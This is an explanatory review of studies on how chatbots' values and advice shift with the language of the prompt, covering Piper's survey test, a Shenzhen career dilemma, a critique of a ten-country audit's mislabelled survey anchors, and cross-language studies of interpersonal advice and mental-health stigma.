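Most of the experiments so far asked for a number or a yes-or-no answer, but chatbots normally answer in their own words. The journalist Kelsey Piper compared both kinds of answer in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), an article for the online magazine *The Argument*. She took 15 questions from the World Values Survey, keeping some as written and rewording others as a user's request for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, for 810 replies in total.

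Agree-or-disagree questions got nearly the same answers in every language. The models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's and that men are better suited to leadership, although many people around the world agree. The models often declined to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, but those that answered typically agreed strongly. According to Piper, only 12% of people in the World Values Survey agree strongly.

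Refusals varied more across languages than opinions did. On borderline questions, the models refused one or two times out of three in English, and sometimes in French or Spanish, but generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. The uniformity across languages therefore applies only to replies that contained an opinion.

Open questions produced more variation. One user wanted to join a protest against new labour laws and asked what to tell a worried sister. DeepSeek helped the user reassure her in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, so Piper attributes the difference to DeepSeek rather than to the language. It may not be a difference in values, because a careful adviser might mention that protesting is riskier in China than in most English-speaking countries.

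### Which qualities children should learn

In the World Values Survey, people see a list of 11 qualities and choose up to five that they consider especially important for children to learn at home. In Chinese, ChatGPT named good manners, independence and hard work. In English, it named tolerance and respect for other people, then independence and perseverance.

Training on Chinese text can't alone explain ChatGPT's emphasis on manners and diligence, even if Chinese writing values them more. DeepSeek was also trained on Chinese text, but when Piper asked it in Chinese, its answers consistently put tolerance first. Piper concluded that people should be slower to attribute to culture what may be random variation. The two models' answers may also differ less than their lists suggest, since DeepSeek's included the point that a child who respects others will naturally have good manners.

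King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) gives the percentage of people who chose each quality. It takes its French and Spanish figures from the European Values Study and does not cover India.

| Country | Good manners | Independence | Responsibility | Hard work | Tolerance | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 84 | 79 | 79 | 71 | 61 | 21 |
| United States | 52 | 56 | 59 | 68 | 71 | 39 |
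| France | 74 | 36 | 64 | 41 | 84 | 47 |
| Spain | 83 | 47 | 82 | 24 | 82 | 38 |
| Mexico | 86 | 33 | 66 | 39 | 67 | 24 |
| Egypt | 96 | 14 | 74 | 60 | 78 | 11 |

On this question, ChatGPT, an American model, came closer to Chinese opinion than DeepSeek, a Chinese one. The three qualities in ChatGPT's Chinese list rank first, joint second and fourth in China, while tolerance, DeepSeek's first choice, ranks fifth.

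The survey doesn't support the explanation for diligence, though. Americans choose hard work almost as often as Chinese people do, so ChatGPT misjudged Americans when it left hard work out of its English answers. Chinese people also choose independence much more often than Americans, and obedience less often (6% against 21%). Both results reverse the usual contrast between individualist and interdependent societies.

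Short lists also exaggerate some differences and hide others. Suppose ChatGPT named good manners in every Chinese reply and in no English one. The replies would differ by 100 percentage points, while the two populations differ by 32, so the reproduced difference would be 3.1 (100 divided by 32). Independence appears in both lists, so its reproduced difference would be 0, although the populations differ by 23 points.

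A single ranking of the qualities children should learn can't suit all of Piper's languages. A model that always put tolerance first would match French and American answers, but Egyptians put manners first and rarely choose independence. In Spanish, the best ranking depends on the country, since tolerance is almost level with manners in Spain but 19 points behind in Mexico.

As with DeepSeek's answer, Chinese prompts did not bring out Chinese priorities in four smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested on dilemmas about Chinese social values. None of the four supported these values noticeably more in Chinese than in English, and Mistral-7B supported them much less, scoring 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and the competing option was short-term or personal gain, which people in many countries would also reject.

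### What three runs can show

Three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a model gives a particular answer. If a model puts tolerance first all three times, its true rate could still be as low as about 37%, because a model with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Comparing two languages is even harder. Suppose all three Chinese replies put manners first and none of the three English replies do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six replies put manners first, and two of them separate the languages completely. Chance alone would produce a split this extreme 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Comparing English with five other languages, on 15 questions and three models, also gives 225 opportunities to find a striking difference by chance.

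The evidence for uniform answers is better, because runs can be pooled across languages. If a model gives the same answer in all 18 runs of a question, it probably gives that answer at least 85% of the time on average across the six languages. Piper's closed questions can therefore rule out large differences on gender equality, but they can't show whether a model is slightly less emphatic in Arabic.

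### Format or subject

The format of a question may not be the main reason some answers varied more than others. Several open questions also got uniform replies. In every language, the models told a user whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. ChatGPT advised a parent who disapproved of a son being gay to listen without judgement, in Arabic and Chinese as well as English. The question about children's qualities, Piper's main example of variation, is a closed survey item that ChatGPT answered at length. Piper also observed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in another language, which might explain some of the uniformity in either format.

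A closed question with a finer scale can reveal differences that agree-or-disagree questions miss. In *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (2026), an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, four newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic rated topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, giving 20 ratings per topic and language. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable, which matches Piper's finding. But homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower in Arabic, and religion scored higher. A model could plausibly rate homosexuality lower in Arabic and still give the parent the same compassionate advice.

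Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used much tighter controls and also found that the effect of language depends on the subject of the question. They gave more than thirty models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages and varied details such as the order of the answers. Some questions produced total agreement within and between models, while others produced disagreement. All the consistent instruction-tuned models seemed to answer differently by language, but only on certain questions.

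In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended replies from 21 models to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. GPT-4o judged which values each reply favoured. In English, every model leaned towards secular values and self-expression and away from tradition and security. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. Piper's broad picture of secular, liberal chatbots therefore also holds for ordinary requests, with Hindi as a partial exception.

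### A job in Shenzhen and ageing parents

*The Missing Sentence* (2026), a blog post by pakesmichael, describes a small informal test with a single dilemma. A 28-year-old user works in Shenzhen, likes living there and has good career prospects, but their ageing parents have found them a stable job back home and keep urging them to return. In July 2026, the blogger put this dilemma, in Chinese only, to two Chinese models and two American ones, one of which ran in two modes. Each version answered five times, in a new conversation each time.

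After seeing one reply from Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the blogger fixed the wording of the prompt and three yes-or-no criteria for the replies:

- whether the reply questions the user's motives for staying, such as pride
- whether it treats marriage and buying a home as milestones that the user is falling behind on
- whether it makes the user's own will decisive, in words such as "it's your life"

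A feature counted as a model's default only if it appeared in at least four of the model's five replies, and doubtful cases counted as absent. The finding that had prompted the test did not meet this threshold. Kimi's first reply had included a question about whether the user was resisting the move to avoid admitting defeat, which looked like a collectivist suspicion of personal ambition. But only two of Kimi's five replies cast doubt on the user's motives, and one of those was a doubtful case. Marriage and housing appeared as milestones in only one reply. The third criterion gave a much clearer result.

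| Model | Country of developer | Replies that make the user's will decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode | China | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini Flash, extended thinking | United States | 5 of 5 |

Even excluding Kimi's first reply, which came before the rules, chance would separate Kimi from the others this completely only about once in 700 times. The difference is therefore probably real for this prompt, but five replies are too few to show that Kimi never tells users the decision is theirs. The result might differ for other dilemmas.

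All 25 replies gave the same practical advice, which was to agree on a trial period of two or three years with concrete targets, visit and call more often, and get the parents health insurance. The replies differed by model on who has the right to decide. GPT-5.5's replies usually included a question about whether the user would consider going back if the parents weren't pushing, which frames the parents' wishes as pressure to be set aside. Kimi's replies never included this question, and all of them presented the decision as something to negotiate with the parents.

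It isn't clear which answer is closer to Chinese opinion. King's College London reports that 98% of people in China agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, compared with 40% in the United States. But people can accept that duty without believing that children must move home, and all 25 replies made some provision for the parents. An answer that stresses the user's own choice isn't necessarily a translated American idea. In four of its five replies, DeepSeek described true filial piety as living one's own life well and being strong enough to support one's parents. The blogger suspects that this line comes from Chinese online advice, but doesn't read Chinese and couldn't check.

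pakesmichael had expected human raters to be the main source of cultural differences, which would make Chinese and American models answer differently. DeepSeek's replies count against a simple version of this hypothesis, because they resembled the American models' replies more than Kimi's. Moonshot's raters or its instructions to them might still explain Kimi's answers, but the blogger had no information about either.

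Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a rater's nationality might have little effect. The first is that people from the same country disagree. When the researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several replies to the same request, preferences varied widely within every country.

The second is that raters can reward only the replies they see. When a model produced four replies to the same request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included any that favoured tradition. If all four replies said "it's your life", raters who wanted the user to reach an agreement with the parents could not teach the model to suggest one. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised the share to 60%, so raters' culture could have more influence if companies collected ratings this way.

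The Shenzhen test has weaknesses besides its size. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped design it, did the initial scoring and drafted much of the post. The blogger rescored the third criterion without looking at Claude's scores and agreed on all 25 replies. But the blogger relied on machine translation and keyword searches, and no native speaker had reviewed the translations. The blogger also prompted the models only in Chinese, so the test can show differences between models but not whether their answers change with the language, and Kimi might leave out the same sentence in English.

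## Personal dilemmas from ten countries compared with survey data

The Shenzhen test used one dilemma in one language, with no human answers to the same question. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a 2026 audit by the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata, put ten dilemmas to three models for users from ten countries and compared the advice with the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than the survey figures in nine of the ten countries, but most of those figures come from survey questions about unrelated subjects.

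### From a dilemma to a survey gap

Six of the ten dilemmas involve a degree that the user's parents chose, a wife whose husband wants her to stop working, a manager's bad decision, an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad. The other four involve therapy that the family considers shameful, a religious event that clashes with a professional one, a doctor's disputed treatment, and a relative who is harming others. Each ends with "What should I do?"

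Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every prompt once, at temperature 0. For nine countries, the prompts came in three versions: in the country's language with no country named, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This gave 810 replies. The American results came from another 30 replies to English prompts that named no country.

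Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The final score is the average of the two.

In the dilemma about the wife's career, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband, with both families behind him, expects her to leave her job and run the household. She doesn't want to. Jeripity Venkata takes a score of 3.9 for India as an example and subtracts an "anchor", which is meant to be the average Indian answer to a related survey question, converted to the same range:

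**Survey gap** = 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82

A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the survey answers. The 2.08 is India's average across all five survey questions in the audit, but the paper's table of anchors lists 1.00 for this dilemma in India, which would make the gap +2.90.

### The reported gaps

The average gap across all replies is +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) have similar gaps, and Gemini's is smaller (+0.46). The table shows the published gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan. The other gaps are calculated from the audit's average scores and anchors.

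| Country | Average score of the advice | Average anchor | Survey gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

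The paper describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but India ranks fifth in its figures. Advice for Indian users was the least individualist, almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale.

The gap was largest for the wife's career (+1.85), the arranged marriage (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44), and close to zero for the religious event (−0.04). The advice was clearly more collectivist than the anchors only on the manager's bad decision (−0.26), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to the cautious tone of professional writing about work.

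### What the survey questions ask

The audit gives a code and a label for each survey question the anchors are based on. The official World Values Survey questionnaire shows what the codes stand for.

| Code | Label in the audit | Dilemmas | Subject of the survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Degree, manager, doctor | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender | Wife's career | Confidence in universities |
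| Q45 | Divorce | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q31 | Obedience | Eldest child, harmful relative | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | Therapy, religious event | Importance of religion in life |

Only the label for Q6 is correct, so eight of the ten dilemmas have the wrong benchmark. In the World Values Survey's code list, divorce is Q185 and obedience is Q17. The survey also has closer matches for some of the dilemmas. For example, Q38, on the duty to care for parents, is a closer match for the eldest child's dilemma.

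The wrong codes matter because the audit's numbers also seem to come from the wrong questions. On the question about executives, a higher number means stronger disagreement that men make better executives than women. The average is 3.37 out of 4 in the World Values Survey's German data, 3.24 in its American data and 2.68 in its Chinese data. The audit's "obedience" anchors for the three countries are 5.00, 4.65 and 3.08, which fall on a straight line when plotted against these averages.

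The "divorce" anchors also fit the question about authority. Japan has the highest, 5.00, and Nigeria the lowest, 1.00. In the World Values Survey, 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, while 90.6% of Nigerian respondents called it a good thing. The anchors would be a strange measure of attitudes to divorce, because they put India (2.39) above the United States (2.10). Rojas López (2026), in *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo*, analysed the survey's answers from 63 countries and territories and found that acceptance of divorce rises with national income, gender equality and religious disbelief.

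The evidence on the other two questions is less direct. Germany's "gender" anchor, 2.09, would make Germans more traditional than Russians (2.75) about women's careers. The figure makes more sense as a measure of confidence in universities, which about three quarters of Germans expressed in the World Values Survey. Likewise, the high American "authority" anchor, 4.10, fits the survey's finding that more than two thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the government. If these anchors come from Q71 and Q75, the audit treats trust in universities as support for wives staying at home, and distrust of the government as willingness to question a doctor.

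Jeripity Venkata tested the choice of questions by having GPT-4o match the ten dilemmas to the same five survey variables. Its matches were the same as the original ones for seven dilemmas. But this checks whether the labels suit the dilemmas, and it could not have exposed the mistake if GPT-4o was given only the labels.

### How the scale changes the gaps

The conversion to a 1-to-5 scale has a separate problem. According to the paper, it uses the lowest and highest possible answers to each question, so only an average equal to the highest possible answer should become 5.00. That formula would convert Germany's 3.37 out of 4 to 4.16 and Japan's 2.79 out of 3 on respect for authority to 4.59, but both have anchors of 5.00. The anchors seem to range from the lowest national average to the highest, which exaggerates the differences between countries.

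This choice can change a gap considerably. The religious event dilemma best fits its survey question, and its reported gap is −0.04, but the printed formula would give about +0.5. Neither figure is more correct, because the judges' ratings describe advice and the survey anchors describe attitudes. Someone may consider divorce justifiable and still advise a particular couple with young children to stay together.

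Even with the correct questions, subtracting one number from the other would not show how far the models' advice is from what local people would say, so neither the +0.76 nor the figures for individual countries measure that distance. A direct comparison would need people in each country to answer the same dilemmas and the same judges to score their advice.

### What the advice shows without the anchors

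The judges' scores don't depend on the survey. They average 3.81, so the judges considered the models' advice more individualist than collectivist overall. DeepSeek-V3 also scored how much each reply stressed personal autonomy, and the averages were high for Gemini (4.37), Claude (4.62) and GPT-5.4 (4.64).

DeepSeek-V3's score for family is harder to interpret. The average was 2.77, which Jeripity Venkata takes to mean that the models gave family obligations too little weight. But the published instructions to the judges explain only one scale, from collectivist to individualist. If DeepSeek-V3 also used that scale for family, 2.77 would mean that the replies gave family slightly more weight than a balanced reply would.

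The wording of the dilemmas also encourages individualist advice. In most of them, the user already wants the individualist option. The student deeply hates the degree, the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and the person considering therapy has a doctor's recommendation and feels a real need for help. A model that supports whoever is asking would therefore score as individualist. The dilemma about the eldest child is more open, because the user can see that the parents are struggling. Reversed versions would help distinguish a model that favors individualism from one that sides with the user. For example, the eldest child could want to stay with the parents while friends insist on the job abroad.

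The pattern by topic partly holds. Adding the gaps back to the anchors gives average scores of 4.26 for the wife's career, 4.21 for the arranged marriage and 3.11 for the manager's decision, so the models were more individualist about marriage than about work. But the gaps for the wife's career and the manager's decision differ by 2.11 points, and the advice accounts for only 1.15 of those points. The claim that models are too deferential at work has little support, because 3.11 is close to balanced and was compared with confidence in the government.

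### Do models have an outdated picture of Japan?

Japan's gap is negative for all three models (−0.33 for Claude, −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.79 for Gemini). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models learned a traditional picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented, while the survey shows a more individualist country.

The anchors make a negative gap almost certain. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00, so even the most individualist reply to those dilemmas could only equal the anchor. If Japanese users had received advice with the same average score as the English replies that named no country (4.23), Japan's gap would have been only +0.12. The gap also depends on the scaling, and shrinks from −0.43 to about −0.11 if the printed formula is applied to the questions on religion, authority and executives and the other two are left unchanged.

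Jeripity Venkata also recalculated the gap without the three dilemmas on marriage and women's careers, and it grew to −0.48. The result is still doubtful, because five of the seven remaining dilemmas use the questions about the government or business executives.

There is better evidence that the models treat Japanese users as less individualist than others. Naming Japan in an English prompt lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.50, the same as naming China or Mexico. The models may well be misjudging Japanese users. The Dentsu Institute's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan Revealed by Analysis of the World Values Survey* (2021) describes a public that trusts and values family but dislikes "authority" and feels little duty to provide long-term care for parents. An adviser who assumed that Japanese users feel a strong duty to their parents would misread many of them. The models in *LLMs and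 Cultural Values* made a similar mistake about Japanese attitudes to hard work.

These results suggest a stereotype, but it is outdated only if it used to be accurate. On respect for authority, at least, Japanese opinion hardly changed between 2010 and 2019. The average was 2.73 out of 3 in the 2010 data from the World Values Survey (2021) and 2.79 in 2019. Opinion may have changed before 2010, or the stereotype may never have described it well.

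### The language test

The mislabelled questions don't affect the language test, which compares two versions of the same prompt. Both versions of a dilemma have the same survey anchor for a given country, so the anchor cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other.

The table compares prompts that name the country in both languages. A negative shift means the advice was more collectivist in the country's language than in English. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (three).

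| Model | Shift from English | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 | 0.291 |

After correction, none of the three results is significant at the usual 5% threshold, although Claude's only just misses it. Jeripity Venkata applied this correction to the models' overall gaps but not to the language test.

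The shifts are also small. The largest is 0.144, whereas naming the country in English lowered the average score by 0.52. The largest shift is also 19% of the overall gap of +0.76, but that gap is too uncertain to be as good a comparison. If the judges gave whole numbers, one judge scoring about three replies in ten one point lower would produce a shift of 0.144.

Jeripity Venkata divides the models into three types. In this scheme, Claude treats the user's language as a sign of deference to family and authority, Gemini treats it as a sign of autonomy, and GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. But GPT-5.4's shift was only 0.045 points smaller than Gemini's, so there is little reason to say that Gemini uses the language and GPT-5.4 ignores it.

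Gemini's shift towards individualism also appeared only when the prompt named a country. Without one, its advice was more collectivist in the other languages than in English (d = −0.75), a larger difference than for Claude (−0.39) or GPT-5.4 (−0.32). A simpler explanation is that naming a country in English has an especially strong effect on Gemini (d = −1.21), and the effect is weaker in the country's own language.

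### When the prompt names no country

The effect of language alone matters more for ordinary users. The next table shows scores averaged across the three models, which can be compared with the 4.23 for English prompts that named no country.

| Language and country | Language alone | Language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japanese, Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
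| Chinese, China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Korean, South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russian, Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| German, Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The language shift is −1.08 for Hindi and between −0.13 and −0.33 for the other languages. Each average comes from 30 replies. If scores vary as much as DeepSeek-V3's did (standard deviation 0.73), the standard error of a shift is about 0.19, so only the Hindi shift is clearly larger than chance would explain.

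Hindi also comes close to the pattern expected from full adaptation, because a prompt in Hindi received nearly the same score whether or not it mentioned India. In the survey experiment in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by contrast, switching to Hindi barely changed the models' ratings of religion or of what makes an ideal job. Hindi may affect newer models more, or language may affect advice more than ratings.

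The score for Spanish prompts stayed close to the score for English prompts until the prompt named Mexico, which makes sense because Spanish is spoken in many countries. Chinese is much more closely tied to one country, but naming China still lowered the score from 3.95 to 3.50.

### How reliable the scores are

Some of the Hindi shift could come from the scoring. The published instructions for the judges include the user's country and the reply, but not the dilemma. A judge that associates Indians with collectivism might give the same reply a lower score for an Indian user than for an American.

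The Nigerian results offer a partial check on whether knowing the user's country influenced the judges. The audit used only English for Nigeria, so its prompts with no country named were identical to the American ones. The only difference was that the judges were told the user was Nigerian. The averages were 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, so knowing the country seems to have mattered little. It could matter more for India, where the audit has no such comparison. The audit also can't show what advice a Nigerian would receive in Hausa or Yoruba.

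The two judges' scores correlate at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Random disagreement largely averages out over hundreds of replies, but a bias that both judges share does not. For example, if both rate formal Korean as more deferential than English, identical advice would get different scores in the two languages.

Machine translation could produce similar errors. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate without translating the prompts back to check them, and acknowledges that a phrase such as "family obligation" has connotations in Hindi that it lacks in English. Neither problem easily explains why Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions, since both received the same translations and had the same judges.

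Running each prompt only once matters little at temperature 0, and the two sets of Nigerian prompts that named the country, which were identical, averaged 3.77 and 3.78. The small number of dilemmas is a more serious limitation, because all 840 replies respond to the same ten situations and so are not independent of each other.

Ignoring that replies share a dilemma or a country makes the main significance test too lenient, not conservative as Jeripity Venkata argues. When the analysis accounts for this, the test statistic for Claude's gap falls from 10.80 to between 3.86 and 6.81, depending on the method. The gap is still significant, but another hundred runs of the same dilemmas would add much less evidence than another hundred dilemmas.

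## Everyday advice and real conversations

Several studies from 2026 examine the advice models give users who ask for help with their lives. One covers conflicts with family, friends and colleagues, two cover mental health, and one covers real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They measure how the advice changes with the language, and some also identify which part of the prompt causes the change. None of them shows by itself whether an answer matches the views of the local population, because none put the same questions to both people and models.

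### Six hundred questions about other people

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, with 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. They left out any that users had tagged with a country. In one question, a user wanted to know how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They used a translation program to put the questions into 12 languages, including Japanese, Arabic, Swedish and Portuguese. Eight models answered them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

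Researchers who want to know how a model answers Koreans often skip the Korean and ask in English for a native Korean speaker's answer. Won and Hu tested whether this shortcut produces the same advice. For Korean, their main comparison was between the first two of these routes, and the other two helped to locate the cause of any difference:

- **Native language:** the model reads the question in Korean, answers in Korean and then translates its answer into English for scoring.
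- **Persona:** the model reads the original English question after the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker" and answers in English.
- **Reading only:** the model reads the question in Korean but answers in English.
- **Back-translation:** the model reads an English translation of the Korean version and answers in English.

Won and Hu scored the written advice in three ways. A word-counting program measured 12 features of vocabulary, such as positive tone and references to other people. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and "social attunement", or attention to feelings and relationships. It also rated eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning the next step, solving problems and seeing the situation differently.

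In a separate task, the models chose one of three actions. Confrontation means raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority, disengagement means pausing or reducing contact, and redirection means taking a less direct approach, such as mediation or a compromise. The table shows their choices, averaged across models and languages.

| Route | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
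|---|---|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Back-translation | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Reading only | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Native language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The language shift for confrontation is −5.3 percentage points, from 34.1 to 28.8. Reading the question in another language accounts for 4.0 of those points, so most of the change does not depend on writing in that language. Meaning lost in translation probably doesn't explain the shift, because the back-translated questions made the models slightly more confrontational.

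The persona "You are a native Korean speaker" lowered confrontation by only 1.8 points. In the survey experiments and the ten-country audit, by contrast, naming a country in English generally had a stronger effect than changing the language. The persona is a weaker cue than naming a country because it describes the adviser's first language, not where the user lives.

### Which languages and models shifted

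With the native-language route, the models chose confrontation least often in Japanese, Korean and Chinese (23.0% on average), followed by Arabic, Persian and Turkish (27.5%) and the three Romance languages (30.7%). They chose it 34.1% of the time in German, Dutch and Swedish, the same rate as in English. This order fits the popular picture of East Asians avoiding open conflict, but without human answers to compare with, it could reflect real norms or a stereotype.

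The topic mattered too. On family questions, confrontation fell 9.1 points, from 32.7% with back-translation to 23.6% with the native-language route, compared with a drop of 4.6 points on work questions. A user asking about an intrusive father-in-law is therefore more likely to get different advice in another language than one asking about an annoying colleague.

More than a third of the average shift comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which chose confrontation in 38.4% of cases with back-translation and 19.3% with the native-language route. One of the Gemma models barely changed (26.1% and 25.5%). Rates also differed more between models than between languages. With the native-language route, the largest Gemma model chose confrontation in 46.3% of cases and the smallest in 18.7%.

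### Warmer words, less help

The persona route produced more positive and friendly vocabulary than the native-language route, but GPT-4o rated its advice as less socially attuned, less concrete and less practical. In one example, a user's boyfriend answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5's Korean reply uses redirection, expressing the hope that he won't hear the feedback as an attack. Its reply as a native Korean speaker uses confrontation, telling him that they are "not solving anything" if he can only talk about his intentions.

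Won and Hu emphasise the difference between these two routes, but replies from both scored below the English replies on a combined measure of practical guidance. On average, the native-language replies scored 0.54 standard deviations lower and the persona replies 0.98 lower. The two newest proprietary models differ from this pattern. Claude's persona replies were slightly closer to English than its native-language replies (−0.15 against −0.23), and for GPT-5.5 the two routes were almost level (−0.51 and −0.46).

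The models also may not have received equivalent instructions. The persona prompt asked for a direct answer without an explanation. Won and Hu describe the native-language prompt the same way, but their list of the instructions in each language contains only equivalents of "Respond." If the Korean prompt did not ask for brevity, the models had more room for practical guidance in Korean, so the difference in instructions would not explain why the Korean replies still contained less guidance than the English ones.

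Native-language replies in Japanese, Korean and Chinese scored 0.46 standard deviations below English for social attunement. A simple shift towards an interdependent view doesn't explain this, because an adviser who cared more about harmony should pay more attention to relationships. When the models read these languages but answered in English, the drop was only 0.16 standard deviations. Much of the drop therefore arises when the model writes in the language and translates the reply, since translation can remove polite forms that English lacks.

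Lower-quality answers could explain part of the missing guidance. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) put 20 everyday advice questions to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages. A judge model consistently scored replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To test whether the judge was biased against Hindi, they translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies first written in English still scored higher. Hindi speakers may therefore receive worse advice even if the values behind it are the same.

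The main differences between the native-language and persona routes held up when Won and Hu reworded the persona, discarded the less faithful translations and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, rescore a sample. However, the questions come from people who posted about their problems on an English-language forum, so they may reflect Western assumptions about which conflicts need advice.

### Stigma in Chinese and English

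A decision to see a therapist involves both the self and the group, since a person may worry about how it reflects on them and their family. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* measured GPT-4o's and Qwen3's attitudes towards people who are mentally ill, as well as the stigma about seeking help described earlier. The table gives each model's language shift for Chinese, where positive numbers mean more stigma than in English.

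| Measure | Scale | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How most people treat former mental patients | 1–7 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Own attitude to mental illness | 1–7 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Reactions to a described person | 1–5 | +0.31 | +0.21 |
| What most people believe about depression | 1–6 | +0.52 | +0.14 |
| Own beliefs about depression | 1–6 | +0.22 | +0.44 |

Two of these measures concern what "most people" think. A model could predict more prejudice in China, perhaps correctly, without its own answers being more prejudiced in Chinese. This may explain much of GPT-4o's result for depression, where the shift was larger in answers about other people's beliefs than in answers about its own. Qwen3 showed the reverse pattern, so this explanation is weaker for that model.

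Yes-bias is unlikely to explain everything either. Both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese to the questions about a described person, which contain no statement to agree with. These questions ask, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with the person or how likely the person is to be violent.

The researchers next gave the models two practical tasks. In the first, the models had to detect stigmatising remarks in conversations about a person with mental health difficulties. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of them in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 caught 54.7% and 44.1%. False alarms were about equally rare in both languages.

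The second task was to classify social media posts by the severity of the writer's depression. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. The figures for Qwen3 were 46 and 17. The downward shift in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe cases. Neither model was reliable in English, though, since each classified fewer than half of the posts correctly.

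These prompts named no country, so the shifts come from the Chinese text alone, though they may include effects of translation. With a different translation of the practical tasks, the shifts went in broadly the same direction but differed in size.

### A friend who has no energy

Stigma scores don't measure what a model would advise. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 about a friend who has trouble concentrating and lacks energy, possible signs of mild depression. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

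Jia and colleagues varied both the language and the country in their prompts. Every prompt told the model to answer like a bilingual person from either China or the United States, and they ran each of the four combinations 100 times per model. The experiment therefore measures what language adds when the prompt already names a country.

For the therapist question, language did most of the work. GPT-4o's average was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, and the stated country had no significant effect. For DeepSeek, changing the language moved the average by 23.9 points and changing the country by 13.0. The averages and differences that Jia and colleagues report imply these scores for DeepSeek's four combinations:

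| Country in the prompt | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.9 | 56.2 | 16.7 |
| China | 67.1 | 36.0 | 31.1 |

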